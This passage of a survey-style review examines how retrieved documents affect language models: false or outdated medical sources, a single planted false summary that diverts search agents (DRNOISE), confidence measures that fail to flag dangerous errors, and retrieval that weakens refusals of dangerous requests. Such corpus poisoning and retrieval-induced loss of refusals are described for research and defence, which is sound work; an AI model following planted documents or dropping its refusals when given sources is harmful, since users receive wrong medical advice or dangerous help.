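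| Document supplied | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 88.9 | 70.4 |
| Helpful | 98.7 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| Harmful, written by people | 43.4 | 37.7 | 36.0 |
| False, written from scratch by a model | 2.6 | 4.4 | 0.9 |

Most answers followed the document's stance, even though all three models could usually answer correctly on their own. The documents written from scratch may have misled the models most because they argue directly about the question asked, whereas an ordinary web page may mention the treatment only in passing. The models were misled less often on the COVID-19 questions, where GPT-5 still answered 80.2% correctly with a harmful document and 31.1% with one written from scratch. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers had trained models more thoroughly on that topic.

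Amirshahi and colleagues tested only GPT-4.1 on contradictory documents. On general questions phrased to lean towards the truth, it answered correctly 1.7% of the time with the from-scratch document alone. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39.1% if the helpful one came first and 45.0% if it came second. They conclude that order hardly matters, since the uncertainty ranges mostly overlap. However, results were also about 8 points better with the helpful document second in each of the other two pairings for which they give figures, so order probably has a small effect.

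The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 ten passages, eight from one side and two from the other. With eight helpful passages, it was often right on every question. With eight from-scratch falsehoods and two helpful passages, it was right on only 4.35% of the general questions, even when the wording leaned towards the truth. Amirshahi concludes in the thesis that a single helpful document in an otherwise false pool substantially improves robustness. The one-against-one pairs support this, but two helpful passages barely helped against eight false ones. The larger group always came first, so the experiment changed number and order together. Order is unlikely to be the main reason for the low accuracy, because GPT-4.1 did slightly better in the pairs when the helpful document came last.

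Ordinary reranking by relevance made the imbalance worse. About 77% of the documents on the general questions were falsehoods written by language models, an unrealistically high share. After reranking, they made up 94% of the top ten passages.

The thesis's second study gave five models claims to verify, some from COVID-19 research and some from rumours in the news. When given one document as evidence, the models frequently reversed their verdicts if the document's stance was reversed. This is not necessarily a fault, since a system told to judge a claim by its evidence should change its verdict when the evidence changes. It is more worrying that the verdicts were also unstable with two contradictory documents, and that they depended on the order of the documents.

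### Studies of unequal quality

Real trials often disagree even though their reports contain nothing false. In *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026) tested whether models weigh such trials as experts do. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, a model receives the abstracts or full texts of the studies behind one of a review's conclusions, then answers whether an outcome is higher, lower or no different with a treatment, or whether the effect is uncertain or the data insufficient.

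DeepSeek V3, the best of 25 models, matched the reviewers' conclusions on 62.4% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 60.4%. Clinicians working under time pressure did better but still scored below 75%. Medical fine-tuning did not help, and built-in reasoning gave no consistent advantage.

Two of the published mistakes show why studies should be weighed rather than counted. In one, three trials compared continuous chest compressions by untrained bystanders with compressions interrupted for rescue breaths. No trial found a significant difference in survival, and the model answered "no difference". But the reviewers pooled the patients and found 21% better survival with continuous compressions, with a 95% confidence interval from 1% to 46%. Trials that are inconclusive individually can show a significant difference when pooled, so the model was wrong to infer "no difference" from their agreement.

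The other question was whether starting HIV treatment early raises the risk of a dangerous immune reaction in patients with a fungal infection. One trial found no significant difference, and another found a significantly higher risk. The model's answer agreed with the second trial. The reviewers called the effect uncertain because there were few events, the confidence intervals were wide, and the people who diagnosed the reaction knew which treatment each patient had received, which matters because the diagnosis is partly subjective.

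Models did worst overall on questions where the right answer was "uncertain". Polzak and colleagues also told the models to summarise each study's design and patients and to grade the evidence, but they still had difficulty with conflicting sources. Shuffling the studies made no significant difference.

Agreement among the studies mattered much more. DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of the questions correctly when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41% when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because Polzak and colleagues judged whether a study agreed by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone. When all the studies agreed, the model had therefore already reached the right answer from each of them. The 41% still shows that the model could sometimes combine studies into a conclusion it had not drawn from any one of them, as the chest compression question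 requires.

### Old and contradictory medical literature

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *When Evidence Contradicts*, studied the literature that a medical search might return. They selected 1,476 medicines from the records of Australia's drug regulator and asked six questions about each, on topics such as dosage, side effects and interactions. They took the reference answers from the regulator's patient leaflets. They then searched PubMed for abstracts published between 1975 and 2025 and kept up to 20 per question, spread over different years.

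A classifier estimated the probability that similar sentences from two abstracts contradicted each other, and the highest probability for any pair of sentences became the two abstracts' contradiction score. Five small or medium-sized open models then answered each question using five abstracts, chosen as either the most similar to the question, the most contradictory or the least contradictory.

Javadi and colleagues report that contradictory abstracts lowered the average ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, by 18.2%. In their results for the five models, however, the average fell by only about 13%, from 0.131 with the abstracts most similar to the question to 0.114 with the most contradictory ones. Most of this drop may have little to do with contradiction, because the average was only 0.118 with the least contradictory abstracts. The score was about 3.5%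 lower with the most contradictory abstracts than with the least contradictory ones, and the rest of the drop probably comes from using abstracts that matched the question less well.

Word overlap is also a weak guide to safety. An answer can share nearly every word with the leaflet and give ten times the dose, while a correct answer in different words scores badly. None of the study's three conditions separated the effect of an abstract's age, and the formula for ranking the most similar abstracts gave newer ones a higher score, so the study did not compare old evidence with new. Contradictions appear to be common, since about half or more of the abstracts from 2010 onwards were in the upper contradiction ranges. Some of these may not be real contradictions, for example when one abstract reports that a drug worked in adults and another that it did not work in children.

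A model that recognised outdated advice could resolve many such conflicts itself. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested this ability with ConflictMedQA, which has 4,290 scenarios based on changes to clinical guidelines. Seven models had significant difficulty rejecting incorrect recommendations and often endorsed recommendations that contradicted each other. In the preprint, GPT-4o scored 0.395 and Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.278 on rejecting "pseudo-outdated" recommendations.

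The benchmark tests the models' own knowledge and does not give them contradictory documents. Retrieval was one of the remedies, and it worked best together with training on preferred answers.

### Three copies of an old dose

Suppose a carer asks for the maximum daily dose of a drug for a woman of 70. (The drug and the figures are invented.) The search returns four passages. Three health websites give 40 mg, and the current national guideline gives 20 mg. All three websites copied their figure from the same 2015 leaflet. In 2024 the regulator halved the limit for people over 65, after reports of dangerous heart rhythms.

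A model that follows the majority would answer 40 mg, twice the safe limit. Counting might seem reasonable, since three sources usually deserve more trust than one, but this holds only if they are independent. Say that a website is right 70% of the time and the guideline 90%, and that both doses seemed equally likely before the search. If n of the websites arrived at their figure independently, the odds in favour of 40 mg are

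(0.7 / 0.3)ⁿ ÷ (0.9 / 0.1).

With three independent websites, the odds that 40 mg is right are about 1.4 to 1, a probability of 59%. With one original and two copies, n is 1 and the probability falls to 21%. The copies add no evidence because they would repeat the leaflet's figure whether it was right or wrong.

Counting the documents that support each limit would not show which one is current, even if the documents were independent. If three separate teams had each checked the 2015 limit and reported it accurately, their agreement would provide no information about a limit that changed in 2024. One dated notice that the new limit replaces the old one outweighs any number of such reports.

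To settle the question, the model needs the source of each website's figure, the date of each passage, and whether the guideline replaces the leaflet. It also needs the patient group, the condition treated and the form of the drug. If the woman were 50, the 40 mg limit could still be correct, and the documents would disagree because they cover different patient groups. Much of this information can be lost in the same way as the replacement notice on the 2009 aspirin guideline.

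If the information is there, the model should answer 20 mg and note that older pages still list 40 mg. If it is missing, the model should report that its sources disagree and advise the carer to ask a pharmacist before giving more than 20 mg. It should not present the lower dose as certain just because it looks safer, since too small a dose can also harm a patient.

Under the fact-checking instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, conflicting evidence "must be exposed, not outvoted by repeated or copied passages". *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models checking medical claims give too much credit to several pieces of evidence from the same trial, and that recognising the common origin does not by itself correct this.

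### One false summary among true records

In the dose example, one of the retrieved passages contained the right answer. An agent that runs its own searches may have to combine several records to find the answer, and a false document can cause it to stop early. The benchmark *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks. One task is to find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document names that supplier, so the agent has to work it out from vendor codes, certificate dates and delivery records. Two separate chains of records lead to the same answer, Brindle Components.

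The researchers then added one document to the searchable collection and changed nothing else. The document was a short trade review falsely stating that a different supplier, Orison Fabrication, met both conditions. The table gives averages over three runs. The last column shows how often a model switched to the false answer, as a percentage of the tasks it had solved without the false document.

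| Model | Correct without the false document (%) | Correct with it (%) | Switched to the false answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 | 98.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 | 96.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0 | 5.7 | 61.3 |

The four stronger models lost between 66 and 88 points. Qwen3-32B lost only 7, but it had few right answers to begin with. GPT-5.4 also dropped from 70% to 22% in a second agent program, so the fall was not specific to one program. None of these models is among the leading ones of December 2026.

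The apparent quality of the source had some influence. When the researchers presented the falsehood as a hedged post by an anonymous forum user, GPT-5.4 changed its answer on 54% of the tasks it had solved, compared with 84% for the trade review in the same series of tests. Presenting it as an official audit report had about the same effect as the trade review (83%).

#### Not finding the counterevidence, or not using it

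An agent can adopt the false answer because it stopped before finding records that refute it, or because it found them and did not act on them. *DRNOISE* separates the two with a simple formula. Let r be the probability that the agent finds a refutation before it stops, δ₀ the probability that it gives the false answer without a refutation, and δ₁ the probability that it does so despite having one. The overall probability of the false answer is

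d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁.

With invented values of r = 0.4, δ₀ = 0.95 and δ₁ = 0.3, d is 0.69. If the agent searched longer, so that r rose to 0.8, d would fall to 0.43. If it used refutations better, so that δ₁ fell to 0.05, d would fall only to 0.59. With other values, better use of the evidence could matter more, so a developer needs to know which failure is more common.

An agent that stops searching early can miss a refutation that takes several steps to find. If it needs four successive records and has a 20% chance of stopping before each one, it collects all four only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Allowing it more searches would not help, because it stops before reaching the limit.

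GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was present, 4.5 times per task instead of 7.1. It always found at least one true record, but it retrieved a complete chain in only 16 of the 100 tasks, down from 45. In the run the researchers examined in detail, it switched to the false answer on 68 tasks and had a complete chain in 10 of them. In those 10, it seems to have failed to use the evidence it had found. It may also have found enough evidence in the other 58, because one record can be enough to rule out the false answer.

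In another test, the researchers skipped the search and gave GPT-5.4 all the original records together with the false document. It answered 91 of the 100 tasks correctly and gave the false answer on 8. Those 91 must include at least 59 of the 68 tasks on which it had switched, so the model could nearly always resolve the conflict when it had all the records. This suggests that incomplete searching is the larger problem, but does not prove it, because working from all the records at once is also easier than piecing them together from fragments over several searches.

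Three cases the researchers picked for close reading show both failures. In one, GPT-5.4 stopped after two searches, having found nothing that could confirm or refute the false answer. In another, the question required a branch whose battery storage was online. The agent retrieved a record listing the false branch's battery as under maintenance but still chose that branch.

In the third case, the task was again to find a supplier with punctual deliveries. By its seventh search, the agent had records that identified the right supplier and showed that the wrong one had delivered a shipment at 12:06 instead of 11:30. The ninth search returned the late delivery again, but the agent still named the wrong supplier. Without the false document, it had found the right supplier in five searches.

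With the false document present, GPT-5.4 scored 12 out of 100. A general instruction to verify the answer raised the score to 28, and telling the model to check any summary that directly states an answer against the underlying records raised it to 67. The second instruction describes this kind of false document in advance, so the gain may be smaller for other kinds of misleading documents.

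## Confidence when the evidence is poor

A wrong answer does less harm if something warns the user not to trust it. Developers often hope a confidence score can give this warning, so that the system can withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person. This works only if confidence is lower when the answer is wrong, including when a retrieved document caused the error.

Researchers use "confidence" for three different measurements. Suppose a model answers that the maximum daily dose of a drug is 40 mg. Its stated confidence is the figure it writes next to the answer, such as "90% sure". Its answer probability is the probability it assigned to "40 mg", which developers can see only with access to the model's internal numbers. Its stability is how consistently it answers 40 mg when asked the same question many times. These measurements can disagree. For example, a model could write "90% sure"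 every time while switching between 20 mg and 40 mg.

### How SaFE-Scale measures stability

In SaFE-Scale, confidence means stability. Generation is partly random, so a model's repeated replies to a question (usually 20) can differ. Wind and colleagues count each reply as a vote for one of the answer options, or as a null vote if it contains no recognisable option. Stability is

S = 1 − (−Σ pₐ log pₐ) / log(m + 1),

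where pₐ is the share of votes for a, m is the number of options, and the sum runs over the options and the null vote. The part in brackets is the entropy of the votes. It is 0 when all the votes agree and log(m + 1) when they are spread evenly, so S ranges from 1 down to 0.

A question with four options has five possible votes. If all 20 replies choose the same option, S is 1. If 16 choose one option and 4 choose another,

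S = 1 − (−0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2) / log 5 ≈ 1 − 0.500 / 1.609 ≈ 0.69.

So 80% agreement gives a stability of only 0.69. Dangerous overconfidence requires at least 0.80:

DangerousOverconfidence = 1[ŷ ≠ y] × 1[S ≥ 0.80] × 1[H(ŷ) = 1 or U(ŷ) = 1].

Here ŷ is the option with the most votes, y is the correct option, and H and U are the radiologist's high-risk and unsafe labels. The product is 1 only if the winning option is wrong, stable and dangerous.

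On a four-option question, at least 19 of the 20 replies must agree to meet the threshold, because an 18–2 split gives only 0.798. Raising the threshold to 0.90 or more would require all 20 to agree, but it would lower the rate of dangerous overconfidence only from 8.0% to 7.5% closed-book and from 8.0% to 7.6% with agentic RAG. Nearly all the dangerously overconfident answers were therefore unanimous.

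For three large models, Wind and colleagues collected only three or five replies per question to save computation. With so few replies, a model passes the threshold only if all of them agree, but that can easily happen by chance. A model that picks an option 80% of the time has a 51% chance of picking it three times out of three, but only a 7% chance of picking it at least 19 times out of 20.

### Dangerous errors were almost as stable as correct answers

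The table gives average stability, multiplied by 100, for five of the six conditions:

| Condition | Correct answers | High-risk errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 94.9 | 87.8 | 7.1 |
| Clean evidence | 98.5 | 85.4 | 13.1 |
| Conflict evidence | 98.3 | 88.3 | 10.0 |
| Agentic RAG | 96.8 | 93.0 | 3.8 |
| Maximum context | 91.6 | 81.4 | 10.2 |

High-risk errors were slightly less stable than correct answers in every row, and the difference was smallest with agentic RAG. Wind and colleagues conclude that confidence is not a safety signal under any condition. They suggest that a filter would need a difference of about 30 points, but do not justify that figure.

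Stability helps identify dangerous answers, but not well enough to rely on. Based on the published rates, withholding every answer with a stability below 0.80 would catch about a third of the high-risk errors in the closed-book setting, but only about a fifth with agentic RAG. It would also withhold some correct answers, though at most about a quarter of them in the closed-book setting, because their average stability there was 0.949.

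Wind and colleagues highlight that average confidence in wrong answers rose from 85.4 to 88.3 when they added the distracting sentence to the clean evidence. This is weak evidence that the sentence made models more confident in their mistakes, because the two averages cover different sets of errors and the first is based on only about five errors per model.

Dangerous overconfidence fell in all 34 models when they received clean evidence instead of no documents. With agentic RAG, it fell in 14 models and rose in 18. The average was 8.0% both with no documents and with agentic RAG, so an operator who looked only at the average would conclude that agentic RAG had made no difference.

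Repeated questioning also exposed errors better in some models than in others. In the closed-book setting, Qwen-3-32B made high-risk errors on 8.0% of the questions but was dangerously overconfident on only 3.0%. For Llama-3.3-70B, the figures were 9.0% and 8.0%. Asking again would therefore have revealed more than half of Qwen's high-risk errors but few of Llama's, possibly because Qwen, unlike Llama, could reason in writing before answering and so could reach its answers in different ways.

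### Why one document can make repeated answers agree

In SaFE-Scale, the model generated all 20 replies to a question from the same retrieved text, without repeating the search, so any false passage in that text was present every time.

Suppose a model repeats whatever its document states 98% of the time. The chance that at least 19 of 20 replies match the document is then 94%, whether the document is true or false. By Bayes' rule,

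P(false | stable) = P(stable | false) × P(false) / P(stable).

If true and false documents produce stable answers equally often, P(stable | false) equals P(stable), so P(false | stable) equals P(false). When one document in ten is false, one stable answer in ten is wrong, and checking stability doesn't help the user judge whether an answer is correct.

Repeated sampling can expose a false document that the model follows only some of the time, because the replies are likely to differ. If the model follows the document 70% of the time, the chance of 19 matching replies is below 1%. Repeated sampling does not expose a false document that the model follows every time, since the replies all match.

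Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, measured this effect in two older models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They sampled ten replies per question and calculated several uncertainty scores, one of which roughly counts the different answers among the ten. On one question set, Mistral's score fell from 4.18 without documents to 1.08 with the right document, and it was also 1.08 with a deliberately irrelevant one. Llama 2's score fell from 4.25 to 1.17 with the right document and to 2.28 with an irrelevant one.

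Some of that agreement may be harmless. If a model replies ten times that the document does not contain the answer, it is consistent and also correct to abstain. But Llama 2 also became more consistent when ordinary search results turned a right answer into a wrong one, with its average score falling from 2.56 to 1.41. The score fell further, to 1.11, when the search results corrected a wrong answer, so a higher score still gave a weak warning of error.

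A better test would vary the evidence as well as the replies. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) proposes changing the search queries, the retrieved documents and the model's reasoning, then checking whether the answer stays the same. This could expose an answer that depends on a single bad passage, but it would not help if every search returned copies of the same outdated leaflet.

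*URAG* (2026) found that more accurate RAG methods were generally less uncertain, with a correlation of −0.76. The exception was REPLUG, which runs the model on each document separately and combines the resulting probabilities. *URAG* attributes REPLUG's greater uncertainty to less reliance on any one passage. The correlation is between averages for whole methods, so it does not show that a method is less certain on the questions it gets wrong.

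### The same two health pages in opposite orders

*When Evidence Conflicts* measures confidence by answer probability instead of stability, using the probability a model gave its chosen answer when only "yes" and "no" were allowed. Its 920 yes-or-no health questions come from HealthContradict, which pairs each question with two web pages, one supporting the right answer and one contradicting it. Six open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered the questions with no page, with each page alone, and with both pages in each order.

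The study scores confidence in two ways. For expected calibration error, it sorts the answers into ten bands by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers. A model that was 90% confident in every answer and right 60% of the time would have an error of 0.30. The other score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so confidence values assigned at random would score about 0.5.

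| Pages supplied | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4 | 0.151 | 0.665 |
| Correct only | 91.6 | 0.057 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect only | 42.5 | 0.456 | 0.477 |
| Both, correct first | 82.5 | 0.084 | 0.754 |
| Both, incorrect first | 71.4 | 0.168 | 0.654 |

Confidence was most informative when the model had a correct page, which is when users least needed a warning. When the model had only an incorrect page, confidence was useless, and accuracy was about 2 points lower on the most confident quarter of answers than on all of them.

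The instructions told the models to answer from the supplied text, which partly explains the result with one false page. A model that followed them could be rightly confident about what the page stated and still be wrong about health. The instructions do not explain the results in the last two rows, where the text supported both answers and only the order differed.

For one question, Qwen3-8B was given two pages and had to answer in one word whether exercise can lower cholesterol. The correct page stated that workouts can raise protective HDL cholesterol and lower triglycerides, and the other stated that exercise does not directly lower cholesterol. The model answered "yes" when the correct page came first and "no" when it came second, each time with a probability that rounds to 100%. The two pages hardly disagree, so a careful answer could have combined them if the test had allowed more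 than one word.

Conflicting pages should make a model less confident. Adding an incorrect page to a correct one lowered average confidence by 5 to 6 percentage points. Adding a correct page to an incorrect one changed it by less than 1 point, whichever page came first. Confidence therefore seems to depend more on which page most influences the answer than on whether the pages conflict.

Qwen3.5-9B came closest to the desired behaviour. Its confidence fell by more than 10 points when an incorrect page was added to a correct one, and its calibration error with both pages was 0.021 or 0.035, depending on their order. But with only the incorrect page, its calibration error was 0.435 and its AUROC was 0.514, so its confidence gave no useful warning.

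Good calibration does not guarantee that a model's confidence will help separate right answers from wrong ones. With the incorrect page first, the medical model Meditron3-8B had a low calibration error of 0.022, but its AUROC was 0.654. A model that was right 71% of the time and reported 71% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not show which answers to check.

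### Stated confidence and noisy passages

Most users see neither answer probabilities nor repeated samples, so the confidence a model states may be the only measure they get. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to state their confidence as a percentage after answering from three Wikipedia passages. The calibration error, averaged over four sets of general-knowledge questions, ranged from 0.41 to 0.58 depending on the model and search method. Stated confidence was therefore poor with retrieval, but these figures include no closed-book comparison, so they don't show that retrieval was the cause.

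A controlled experiment on two of the models gives better evidence of how the passages affect calibration. Each question came with a correct passage, either alone or with two others written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Calibration worsened most when the extra passages supported a wrong answer. In that case, the models stated about the same confidence as with the correct passage alone, even though the evidence conflicted.

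Models' stated confidence rose when they were given extra passages that were only on the same topic as the question, or unrelated to it. Liu and colleagues conclude that more text makes models overconfident even when it adds no relevant information. This is consistent with the MedCounterFact results, where trial reports about absurd treatments concentrated one small model's probability on a single answer.

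Liu and colleagues then trained the models on about 2,000 examples to judge each passage before stating their confidence. The training taught them to ignore irrelevant passages and to rely on their parametric knowledge when passages conflict or none of them helps. On questions with such artificial noise, the average calibration error fell by about 0.11, to between 0.26 and 0.34. These errors are still above 0.25, the level above which Liu and colleagues cite calibration as unsatisfactory. Relying on parametric knowledge when passages conflict is also risky if that knowledge is out of date.

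### Is it fair to criticise stability for not predicting correctness?

Wind and colleagues define their measure as stability and state that it is not a calibrated probability of being correct. One could therefore object to the word "overconfidence", because a model can give the same wrong answer 20 times without indicating that the answer is likely to be correct. A systematic fault could produce the same consistency.

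The objection is right about calibration. A stability of 87.8 does not mean that an answer has an 88% chance of being correct, and the 16–4 split shows that it doesn't equal the share of matching votes either, so calculating a calibration error from such numbers would make little sense.

But stability can serve as a warning signal without being a probability, as long as it is lower for bad answers than for good ones. Developers who filter answers by stability rely on this difference, as do patients who feel reassured when they ask the same question twice and get the same reply. It is therefore a fair standard for judging stability, and stability performs poorly by it, though the differences between averages in SaFE-Scale measure how well stability separates good answers from bad less directly than an AUROC would.

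Other measures can separate right from wrong answers better in tests. Soudani and colleagues adjusted their uncertainty scores using a fact-checking model that estimates how well the document supports the answer. For Llama 2, this raised the AUROC of the score that counts different answers from 0.62–0.70 to 0.72–0.78 across three question sets. However, their method assumes that the document is correct and free of contradictions. If the document is false, the adjustment would make a wrong answer that agrees with it look more certain.

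*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) estimates how useful each passage is for answering the question and uses those estimates to predict errors. In one of its examples, Llama-3.1-8B gave a wrong answer and all the passages had very low usefulness scores. The method should help when evidence is missing, but a false passage that directly answers the question could well score as useful.

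*When Evidence Conflicts* combines the answer probability c with r, a separate classifier's estimate of the risk that the answer is confidently wrong:

score = (1 − α)c − αr.

With α set to 0.5, the system answers the questions with the highest scores and abstains on the rest. When the models had only the incorrect page and the system answered about a quarter of the questions, accuracy was 33.4 points higher than when it selected questions by probability alone. When the models had both pages, with the incorrect one first, the gain was 14.4 points.

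These gains are probably larger than a working system would get. The researchers trained a separate classifier for each arrangement of pages, using examples in which they knew which answers were wrong. A hospital's system would have no label showing whether its only document is the incorrect one. When they trained the classifier to predict drops in confidence instead of known errors, its AUROC with only the incorrect page was 0.460, slightly worse than that of the answer probability.

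None of these alternatives has been tested against harm labels, so it is unknown whether any of them identifies dangerous errors better than stability does. A method that detects errors in general may still miss the dangerous ones. In SaFE-Scale, high-risk errors were slightly more stable on average than wrong answers as a whole (87.8 versus 86.8 closed-book, and 93.0 versus 90.6 with agentic RAG). A filter based on stability could therefore catch harmless mistakes more often than dangerous ones.

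## How retrieved documents change refusals of dangerous requests

Many models also refuse dangerous requests less often when they have retrieved documents. In tests by An and colleagues, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of dangerous questions without documents and to 9.2% with five Wikipedia passages, few of which contained anything harmful.

### Why refusals may not carry over

Developers teach models to refuse mainly through short exchanges in which the model declines a dangerous request. In RAG, the same request comes with several passages of text and an instruction to answer from them. An and colleagues suspect that the model treats this as a task of summarising sources, for which its safety training did not prepare it. Once it starts to answer, it answers as helpfully as it can. Adding documents also makes models abstain less on ordinary questions, so the shift towards answering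 may be general.

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows that training with retrieval present can restore refusals. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B to use a search engine, rewarding only correct answers to harmless questions. The trained model gave harmful answers to 36.3% of the 313 dangerous requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set, up from 27.3% before this training. When the researchers added dangerous requests to the training and rewarded safe replies and safe searches, the rate fell to 0.2%, and accuracy on harmless questions stayed about the same. Retrieval therefore does not make refusal impossible, though the experiment does not prove why the original safety training failed to carry over.

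Researchers have proposed four main causes for why models refuse dangerous requests less often when given retrieved documents. The documents may contain the harmful answer, or text on the topic may bring out dangerous knowledge that the model already has. A longer input may weaken refusals whatever it contains. The instruction to answer from documents may also outweigh the training to refuse. Cleaning up a document collection helps only if the cause is what the documents contain.

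### Harmful content in the documents

An and colleagues put 5,592 dangerous questions to 11 models. A keyword search of Wikipedia supplied five passages for each question, and Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect unsafe text, judged the answers. The researchers also sorted the sets of passages by whether any passage contained a harmful answer. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for seven of the models:

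| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Harmful documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 |

Nine of the 11 models gave more unsafe answers with safe documents than with no documents. Harmful documents were much more dangerous, but the search returned them for only 5.3% of the questions, so they account for little of the overall increase. Without them, Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers would have been about 7.9% instead of 9.2%.

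The first three models in the table were equally safe without documents. With safe documents, the two Llama models' rates of unsafe responses rose more than twentyfold, while Claude's roughly doubled. A safety test without documents would not have shown this difference.

Two automated judges had to agree before a passage counted as harmful, so some of the "safe" passages may have been harmful. But Zhan and colleagues also found that harmful documents contribute little to harmful answers. When they removed documents judged unsafe from the search results of their model trained only for accuracy, its rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell only from 36.3% to 35.2%.

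In the experiment by An and colleagues, the questions that returned harmful documents, many of them about malware, may also have been harder to refuse. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) avoided this problem in *RAG-Safety-Bench* by asking five small open models the same 346 dangerous questions under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article containing the answer, with related articles that lacked the answer, and with articles on harmless, unrelated subjects. Three automated judges decided by majority vote whether each reply was unsafe.

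Every model gave the most unsafe replies with the answer-bearing article and the fewest with unrelated articles. A separate measure counts how often the reply conveyed the specific dangerous information, whether or not the judges classified it as unsafe (in per cent):

| Model | No documents | Answer-bearing | Related | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
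| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Part of the jump with answer-bearing articles is expected, because the articles supplied facts the model lacked. But a model with robust refusals would have refused to give those facts anyway. The two studies are compatible on this point, because a harmful document greatly raises the risk for the question that retrieves it but has little effect on the average if searches seldom return one.

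Harmful text in some of the retrieved documents can also make models decline harmless requests. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines this effect.

### Related text and the model's own knowledge

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that models gave when the retrieved documents were safe. In some, the model used harmless facts for a harmful purpose. In others, it added dangerous details from its training, even though it was told to use only the documents and had not given these details when it had none.

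*RAG-Safety-Bench* tests this explanation with its related articles, which an automated check had found not to contain the answer. These articles made little difference to most models. Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe replies about as often as without documents or less often, and Phi gave them slightly more often, though still rarely. Only Qwen-2.5-7B became clearly less safe. It gave the specific information requested hardly more often than without documents (17.3% against 15.9%), so many of its additional unsafe replies probably gave general guidance on a dangerous activity instead.

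Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that even web pages warning against a harmful activity made models more likely, on average, to comply with requests for help with it.

### Longer input

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, tested 16 models on 1,543 risky requests, each paired with a related web text. The texts averaged about 5,400 words. Without the text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied safely to 94.0% of the requests, GPT-4o to 73.7% and Llama-3.1-8B to 74.2%. With the text, these rates fell to 76.8%, 40.4% and 13.4%.

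The scoring exaggerates the drop because a model given the text had to reply safely twice, once with the request before the text and once with it after, while a model without the text had to reply safely only once. Two independent replies, each safe 74.2% of the time, would both be safe 55% of the time, so the scoring can explain only part of Llama's fall to 13.4%. The texts were also on the topic of the request, so the main comparison does not separate the effects of length and relevance, though Lu and colleagues report that both added to the risk.

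*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of length by padding tasks for AI agents with up to 200,000 tokens of random text. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with the most padding. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or by half according to its results section. But its score on harmless tasks had fallen to zero by then, so it had become less capable rather than more dangerous.

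Length therefore has no consistent effect on refusals, and these inputs were far longer than those in ordinary RAG. An and colleagues used five passages that could total as little as 5,000 characters, or little more than 1,000 tokens. They found that even one document could noticeably change a model's behaviour, though more documents tended to make it worse.

Models in *RAG-Safety-Bench* were safest when given unrelated articles, which is also evidence against the idea that length alone is enough to make them less safe. However, the unrelated articles may have been much shorter than the related ones. In one published example, the three unrelated articles total about 8,300 characters and the three related ones about 33,900.

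### The presence of retrieval and its instructions

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, attribute the decline in refusals to the presence of retrieval itself. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, both without retrieval and as agents that could search either Wikipedia or the web. On XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests, the models refused an average of 97% without retrieval, 80% with Wikipedia, and 78% or 83% with the web, depending on the agent software. On SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful web tasks, they refused 84% without retrieval, 63% with Wikipedia, and 61% or 60% with the web.

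Models were nearly as safe with documents from the open web as with documents from Wikipedia, which suggests that harmful pages were not the main cause. Yu and colleagues then varied the retrieval for one model, LLaMA 3.2 3B. Its refusals fell noticeably with a single document and only slightly further with many more. Better search did not make the model less safe, and sometimes made it slightly safer.

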